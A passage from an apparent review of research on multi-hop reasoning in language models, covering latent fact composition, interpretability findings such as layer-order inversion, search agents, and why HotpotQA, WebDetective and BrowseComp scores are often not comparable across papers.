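Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether ordinary pretraining teaches models to combine two facts when both are given in the prompt. The prompt lists three people's birth years, then introduces three more people, each described only as born in the same year as one of the first three. The model has to complete a sentence giving the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years scores 33.3%.

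Of the models trained from scratch with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did clearly better than guessing, getting about 50% of the answers right. If they guessed evenly whenever they couldn't work out the answer, they worked out about a quarter of the answers. Most of this advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. All the models could find a directly stated birth year almost perfectly in a short prompt, so the difficulty came from the extra hop.

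These models had been pretrained but not trained further to follow instructions or reason. Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5 could follow two or three hops perfectly through tables in the prompt when the prompt repeated the problem. The ability therefore seems to appear late in ordinary pretraining but become reliable in much more capable models, at least on simple look-ups.

### Answers that appear before the bridge

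Biran and colleagues tested only two-hop questions but expected longer ones to work similarly. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Patchscopes on questions with two to four hops and found a different pattern. They tested GPT-J (a 2021 model) and Llama 3 8B on questions where the model had answered the full question and all its parts correctly. The table gives the average lowest layer at which each entity could be read, before filtering out noisy readings.

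| Model | Hops | Bridge entities in order, read at the starting entity | Answer, read at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 3.60, 5.24 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 5.37, 3.59, 8.18 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.08, 7.41 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.61, 5.59, 4.06 | 4.24 |

On two-hop questions, the bridge entity appears well before the answer, as Biran and colleagues found. On Llama's four-hop questions, the answer appears before the first bridge entity, which a strictly step-by-step process could not produce. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion and report that it becomes more common as questions get longer. GPT-J's averages are less clear. Its answer appears just before the second bridge on three-hop questions but after all the bridges on four-hop questions, only 42 of which qualified.

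Liu and colleagues propose that the lower layers recall many related facts at once, including some that belong to later hops, and that attention in the higher layers then selects the answer. On this account, a step-by-step pattern is just the most likely path through the recalled facts, and it is clearest in short questions. A model that knows every fact a question requires may still fail because it recalls too little about the later hops or selects the wrong item.

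A simpler possible explanation for the inversion is that the model directly associates the starting entity with the answer, which could make the answer readable early. Answering every part correctly doesn't rule this out. Liu and colleagues treat shortcuts as one form of this early recall, so they might not see this as an objection. But if this explanation is right, the inversion shows how models behave when a shortcut is available, and not necessarily how they combine facts when there isn't one.

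### Readable is not the same as used

Liu and colleagues also disturbed individual hidden states and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, disturbing the lower layers at the end of the question did more damage than disturbing the starting entity, and the damage grew with the number of hops. In Llama, disturbing the end of the question did much less damage, even though Llama's averages show the clearer inversion. Llama's answer may be readable early without that early representation having much effect on the model's output.

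The same doubt applies to evidence for the step-by-step account. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small models from scratch on invented people and could read out the bridge entities in hop order, with earlier hops in lower layers. They point out that this alone doesn't show that the model relies on those entities, so they also replaced hidden states to see whether the answer changed. This check matters because in the experiment by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, the model's lower layers found the right bridge even on questions where the upper layers couldn't use it.

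Yao and colleagues' models learned to answer questions with up to four hops, but more hops required much more training data. In the larger of their two datasets, three hops took about ten times as many training questions as the two-hop set, and four hops took about 100 times as many. The models also needed more layers as the number of hops grew, as one would expect if each hop needs its own layers. *ACE* (2025) similarly describes neurons in GPT-J and Qwen3-8B becoming active in sequence along the chain of facts.

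A more direct test would replace the model's internal representation of Stevie Wonder, the bridge entity, with that of Michael Jackson while the model processes the "Superstition" question. If the answer changes to Jackson's mother, the model is using the bridge entity. If the answer stays the same, the model reaches it another way. Repeating the swap layer by layer would show where the model stops needing the bridge entity.

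A model may be able both to compute the hops in order and to take a shortcut, so the outcome may well differ from question to question. According to Balesni and colleagues, a 2025 analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues found both real two-hop circuits and shortcut ones. The disagreement is then partly about which route dominates, which probably depends on the model, the number of hops and how often the facts appear together in training.

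### Why benchmark scores can't settle it

Asked when Radiohead's singer was born, one model might find Thom Yorke and then his birthday, while another recalls several facts about Radiohead at once and selects the date. Both give the same answer and get full marks on HotpotQA, so a higher score could mean that a model has become better at taking hops in order or at selecting among recalled facts.

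The usual test conditions make it even harder to tell whether a model computes the hops in order internally. When a model has the passages, it can read the bridge entity from the text. When it writes out its reasoning, it can state "Thom Yorke" as an intermediate answer and then use that as input, so it doesn't have to do both hops in one pass through its layers. A problem remains without passages or written steps, because HotpotQA doesn't exclude questions whose starting entity and answer appear in the same document.

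The main scores also don't separate questions by the type of bridge entity. GPT-4o's scores on SOCRATES differed by nearly 80 points between questions bridged by a country and those bridged by a year, so the same model could look good or bad at latent reasoning depending on the mix of questions in a benchmark.

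## Searching for the evidence

Researchers now use HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue mostly to test systems that have to find the passages themselves. Some are retrievers, which rank documents for a language model to read, and others are search agents such as Search-R1 and ParallelSearch. *SEARL* (Feng, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the three sets to test an agent that builds its own tools.

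Unlike the 2018 full-wiki baseline, which searched only once, an agent can search for the bridge entity after it has found the name.

### One search loop

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *ReSeek*, give an example in which an agent must find the birth date of the person who created the show *Saddle Rash*. Their agent works like this:

1. It searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia for "creator of Saddle Rash" and gets the three closest passages.
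2. It reads them. They describe the show and name its creator, Loren Bouchard, but don't give his birth date.
3. It judges the results useful but insufficient, and searches for "Loren Bouchard birth date".
4. It finds the date in the new results and answers.

A system that searches only once fails on this question. Search-R1 also failed, staying with its first line of search. The agent gets at most four turns per question, so a four-hop chain that takes one search per hop leaves no turn to replace a bad query.

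Li and colleagues teach the agent the judgement in step 3 by rewarding it for agreeing with an automatic verdict, which depends on how closely the search results match the final answer. This is an odd standard for a chain question. The passages about *Saddle Rash* contain no birth date, so they could well be judged useless, even though they supply the name the agent needs next.

### What goes into the score

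An agent can fail to give Bouchard's birth date in several ways. The search engine may not return the right page (retrieval), the agent may overlook the date on the page (reading), or the agent may see Bouchard's name but not use it in the next query (composition). The agent can also succeed without searching if it remembers the date (memory). The usual score records only whether the final answer was right.

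Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CMASS*, measured how much memory contributed by testing three models with and without search. They used 204 HotpotQA chain questions, after correcting faulty ones and dropping those they could not verify. The models searched ClimbMix, a collection of 553 million documents that other researchers assembled to train language models.

| Model | From memory | With search | Searches and page reads per question |
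|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 89.7% | 94.6% | 6.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 36.8% | 65.7% | 10.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 27.5% | 70.1% | 17.0 |

With search, GPT-6.1 Sol scores about 25 points higher than Qwen, but most of that lead comes from questions it could already answer without searching. Searching raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score by five points and Qwen's by 43. Qwen's larger gain doesn't show that it searches better, because GPT-6.1 Sol had little room to improve. A more direct comparison is the share of hops for which a model's searches found a supporting document, which was 90.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 83.9% for Qwen.

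Across four question sets, GPT-6.1 Sol missed 34 of 423 questions when it searched. To find out what caused these errors, the researchers put the supporting documents straight into the prompt, and the model answered 32 of the 34 correctly. Reading and composition are evidently not what limits this model once it has the right documents in a tidy form. Each result comes from a single run, however, so the model might also have answered some of the 32 correctly on a second attempt at searching.

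Li and colleagues tried to stop models from answering from memory by rewriting questions to be about invented people, so that Taylor Swift becomes "Lila Starling", and adding matching articles to the 2018 Wikipedia. Their models scored 0.1% without search, and their best agent scored 6.1% with it, compared with 38.9% on HotpotQA. They consider the new set a cleaner measure of reasoning, partly because a model less than half the size scored almost the same. But scores this close to zero can hardly distinguish two models. The set also includes rewritten single-hop questions, and a system that searches once scored 58.5% on one of the original single-hop sets but 1.2% on the new set. It seems likelier that the systems could not find the new articles, or that something went wrong in the rewriting, than that none of them could reason.

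#### Better retrieval and better answers

An average such as Recall@10 can be misleading for a multi-hop question, because one missing document can break the chain of reasoning. *QueryFlow* (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports how often the top ten documents include every gold document. On MuSiQue, the established retriever HippoRAG 2 found 64.4% of the gold documents, and the paper's own system, QueryFlow, found 61.6%. But QueryFlow found the complete set for 37.8% of questions, compared with only 31.1% for HippoRAG 2.

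Finding all the needed documents more often doesn't always lead to better answers. On HotpotQA, HippoRAG 2 found both documents for 79.8% of questions, while another retriever, GFM-RAG, found both for 76.7%. Yet the same language model answered 70.1% of questions correctly with HippoRAG 2's results and 71.8% with GFM-RAG's.

A system's overall score and its recall of key documents can move in opposite directions. When a system in *Agent-Orchestrated Adaptive RAG* (Maharjan, Kaur and Molyet, 2026) split MuSiQue questions into sub-questions, its overall score rose from 0.786 to 0.809 while its recall of key documents fell from 0.833 to 0.604. The test was probably very small, since one reported rate, 0.063, matches one success in 16.

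If a team changes the search component and keeps the model, documents, questions and scoring rule the same, a higher score is good evidence that the new component helps that model on those questions. But the gain could come from finding a single page that states the answer, so it is weak evidence that the system combines facts better.

### Why two "HotpotQA" scores may not be comparable

Most papers from 2025 and 2026 don't test on all of HotpotQA. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) draws up to 1,000 questions from each dataset, and *LENS* (2026) uses 125, 250 or 500 of the 7,405 validation questions. If a system's true accuracy is 60%, chance can move its score by about nine points either way on 125 questions and by about three on 1,000. Averaging over several runs, as the first paper does, reduces the variation in the model's replies but not the error from sampling the questions.

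The documents searched also differ between papers. Huang and colleagues pool the gold and distractor paragraphs of their 1,000 HotpotQA questions into a collection of 9,811 documents. Each question has two gold paragraphs, so as many as one document in five is gold for some question. In all of Wikipedia, at most 2,000 paragraphs among millions would be gold for the same questions. Some papers use both kinds of collection. *R-Search* (2025) searches the 2018 Wikipedia for Bamboogle questions, but uses dataset-specific collections for HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue.

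The third difference is the scoring rule. Huang and colleagues report several scores for the same answers to the same 1,000 questions:

- 56.7% on exact match
- 69.5% if a reply counts whenever it contains the stored answer
- 69.6 on word-overlap F1
- 78.6% when a language model judges the replies

The choice of scoring rule can also change which system scores higher. On HotpotQA, GFM-RAG beats LinearRAG by one point when a reply only has to contain the stored answer, but loses by 3.4 points when a language model judges the replies.

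These differences add up. The table sets one of Li and colleagues' results beside one of Huang and colleagues'.

| | ReSeek | QueryFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Model that answers | Qwen2.5-7B, trained to search | Qwen3.5-9B |
| Documents to search | 2018 Wikipedia | 9,811 pooled documents |
| Main score | 38.9% (exact match) | 78.6% (language-model judge) |
| Exact match | 38.9% | 56.7% |

QueryFlow's main score on HotpotQA is 40 points higher than the other paper's, but about 22 of those points come from the scoring rule. The other 18 could come from the newer model, the much smaller collection, the sample of questions or the retriever itself, and the two papers give no way to separate these effects.

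The same system can have different scores on the same dataset in different papers. Li and colleagues list Search-R1 at 37.0% exact match on HotpotQA, while *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning for Reasoning towards Multi-Step Multi-Source Search in Large Language Models* (2025) lists two versions of it at 31.2% and 32.8%. This gap of four to six points is larger than ReSeek's 1.9-point lead over Search-R1. Li and colleagues compared the set-ups of seven earlier search-agent papers and found that no two used the same combination of test sets, documents and scoring rules.

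Some of the scoring rules affect training as well as testing. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards an agent with the F1 score of its answer whenever that score is at least 0.3. An agent that wrongly gave Thom Yorke's birthday as 7 October 1969 would get two-thirds of the full reward.

### Questions that give away the route

Standard scores also depend on how much help the question gives. *Demystifying deep search* distinguishes two kinds of hint and illustrates both with a family of Australian footballers.

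- **Path hints.** The question spells out the steps, as in "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?" An agent only has to carry them out in order. HotpotQA's chain questions are of this kind.
- **Specification hints.** The question piles up constraints until only one answer fits. It might ask for a presenter on the radio station 5AA who is a former footballer and at least 20 years older than his wife, a Labor candidate in 2007. An agent can look for people who meet some of the conditions and check the rest.

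The answer to both is Graham Cornes. In WebDetective, the paper's own benchmark, the question is just "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" The agent has to find the path through Kane's brother and the brother's stepmother on its own.

#### Building a question without hints

In the ordinary Wikipedia this would be a one-hop question, so the researchers hide the direct route:

1. They start from a single-hop question whose starting point and answer both have Wikipedia pages, and remove the direct link between the two.
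2. A program finds the shortest other path through Wikipedia's links. Here it runs from Kane to his brother Chad, to Chad's stepmother Nicole, and to her husband Graham.
3. A language model, Qwen3-235B, tries the question three ways. It must fail with no evidence, succeed with the sentences from every link, and fail whenever any one of those sentences is missing.
4. Two researchers check that the evidence is needed and sufficient, and that the wording gives no hint. They kept 200 of about 450 questions.
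5. The agent searches a closed copy of Wikipedia that hides each name on the path until the agent has visited the page before it.

The third step resembles the deletion test behind the Behavioral Necessity Rate, but the designers use it to choose the questions and run it with only one model, Qwen3-235B. A stronger model may remember what that one did not. The evidence also does not always prove the answer. For example, Chad's stepmother's husband is presumably Chad's father, but he is Kane's father only if Chad and Kane share a father.

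#### Separate scores for search, synthesis and refusal

WebDetective first asks whether an agent had every fact on the path. A fact counts if the agent visited the page that states it, or if the model can fill in a blank such as "Kane Cornes has brother ___". The share of questions with no missing fact is the knowledge score. Two F1 scores then measure what the agent did with its knowledge:

- **Knowledge utilisation** combines the share of fully covered questions that the agent answered correctly with the share of its attempted answers that were both correct and fully covered.
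- **Good refusal** combines the share of questions with a missing fact that the agent declined to answer with the share of its refusals that were justified in this way.

The paper tested 25 models from 2025. These six show the range.

| Model | Correct answers | Every fact available | Knowledge utilisation F1 | Good refusal F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 56.0% | 71.0% | 49.4 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | 50.5% | 79.0% | 49.6 | 8.9 |
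| Grok 4 | 50.5% | 74.0% | 56.2 | 37.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 44.5% | 74.0% | 48.5 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 21.5% | 72.5% | 24.2 | 6.6 |
| Doubao 1.6 Flash | 13.5% | 54.5% | 19.5 | 54.0 |

GPT-5's figures imply that it had every fact for 158 of the 200 questions and answered 88 of those correctly. It lacked at least one fact for the other 42, but it declined to answer only two of them and got 13 right. Grok 4 had the same number of correct answers but was much better at declining when it lacked a fact, a difference that the usual score would not show. With 200 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about seven points, so the order of the top four models is uncertain.

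The paper concludes that the main bottleneck is synthesis, meaning putting the evidence together, but its method of measurement makes this less certain. A blank such as "Kane Cornes has brother ___" reveals which relation matters, and a question without hints is supposed to test whether the model can work that out. A model that can fill in "Chad" but doesn't identify the brother as the link when answering the full question will be counted as having the fact and failing to use it. Some of the failures that the paper attributes to synthesis are therefore probably failures to identify which facts were needed.

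Removing hints also doesn't make questions more like ordinary use in every respect. People who ask about Kane Cornes's father can usually read the answer on Kane's page. WebDetective shows what an agent does when the obvious page lacks the fact. This happens with obscure subjects, but less often than readers might infer from its scores.

### Tests with longer searches

Other researchers have made the search itself harder. FRAMES tests finding documents and reasoning across them together. In the deletion experiments, however, models kept most of their correct answers to a sample of its questions after losing a hop's evidence. Running agents on the full set is also expensive, so *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) ran 64 attempts at each of 50 randomly chosen questions. Many attempts give a precise score for those 50 questions, but an accuracy of 50% on them could still differ from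 accuracy on the full set by about 14 points. The paper also counted any run that took more than two minutes as wrong, so the score partly measures speed.

BrowseComp makes agents search the open web. Its question writers work backwards from an answer, adding constraints until it is hard to find but easy to check. Because the web changes, two agents tested months apart may not see the same pages. BrowseComp-Plus avoids this problem by using a closed collection of about 100,000 documents, which contains the evidence and difficult distractors.

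Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues moved 80 BrowseComp-Plus questions to ClimbMix, a collection about 5,500 times larger than the original. In October 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 85.0% of them with search, Gemma 4 31B 27.5% and Qwen 3.5 9B 16.3%. These scores are much further apart than on HotpotQA, and GPT-6.1 Sol needed about three times as many searches and page reads per question. The team kept only questions whose evidence it could verify in ClimbMix, sometimes after rewording the question, so these 80 may be easier or harder than the rest.

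Without documents, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 52.5% of 80 BrowseComp-Plus questions, although *DeepStress* (2026) states that models can't do this because the material is too recent. The model may have used inference and good guesses as well as recall, but either way it didn't need to search to answer more than half of the questions.

The constraints don't always force an agent to do the intended research either. One BrowseComp-Plus question describes a magazine article about the editor's great-aunt, who had worked in Alaska, and a second article, published about 24 years later, on Native Americans, which drew on a passenger's letter about meeting them. The agent must name the letter's writer, who is Edward Winslow, a passenger on the *Mayflower*. It could guess this from the last clue without identifying the magazine. When Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues had another model audit their evidence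 for this question, it found that three of the seven constraints had only partial support and that no document named the magazine.

*LAKEQA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026; a different team from *DTKG*'s) lengthens the reasoning chain as well as the search. Its 1,007 tasks need about 13 documents each, from about 40 million files of Wikipedia pages and US government data. In one task, an agent has to identify which elementary school had the fewest violent incidents among those with small classes in the neighbourhoods around Clinton Hill, Brooklyn. It must find the neighbourhoods, then their schools, the class sizes and finally the incident records.

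All seven models tested scored below 35%, and GPT-5.2 got 18.4% exact match. The logs show that most failures came from not finding or not opening a document the task needed. But long chains are hard even when every step is easy. A model that got each step right 95% of the time would complete only about half of the tasks that took 13 independent steps.
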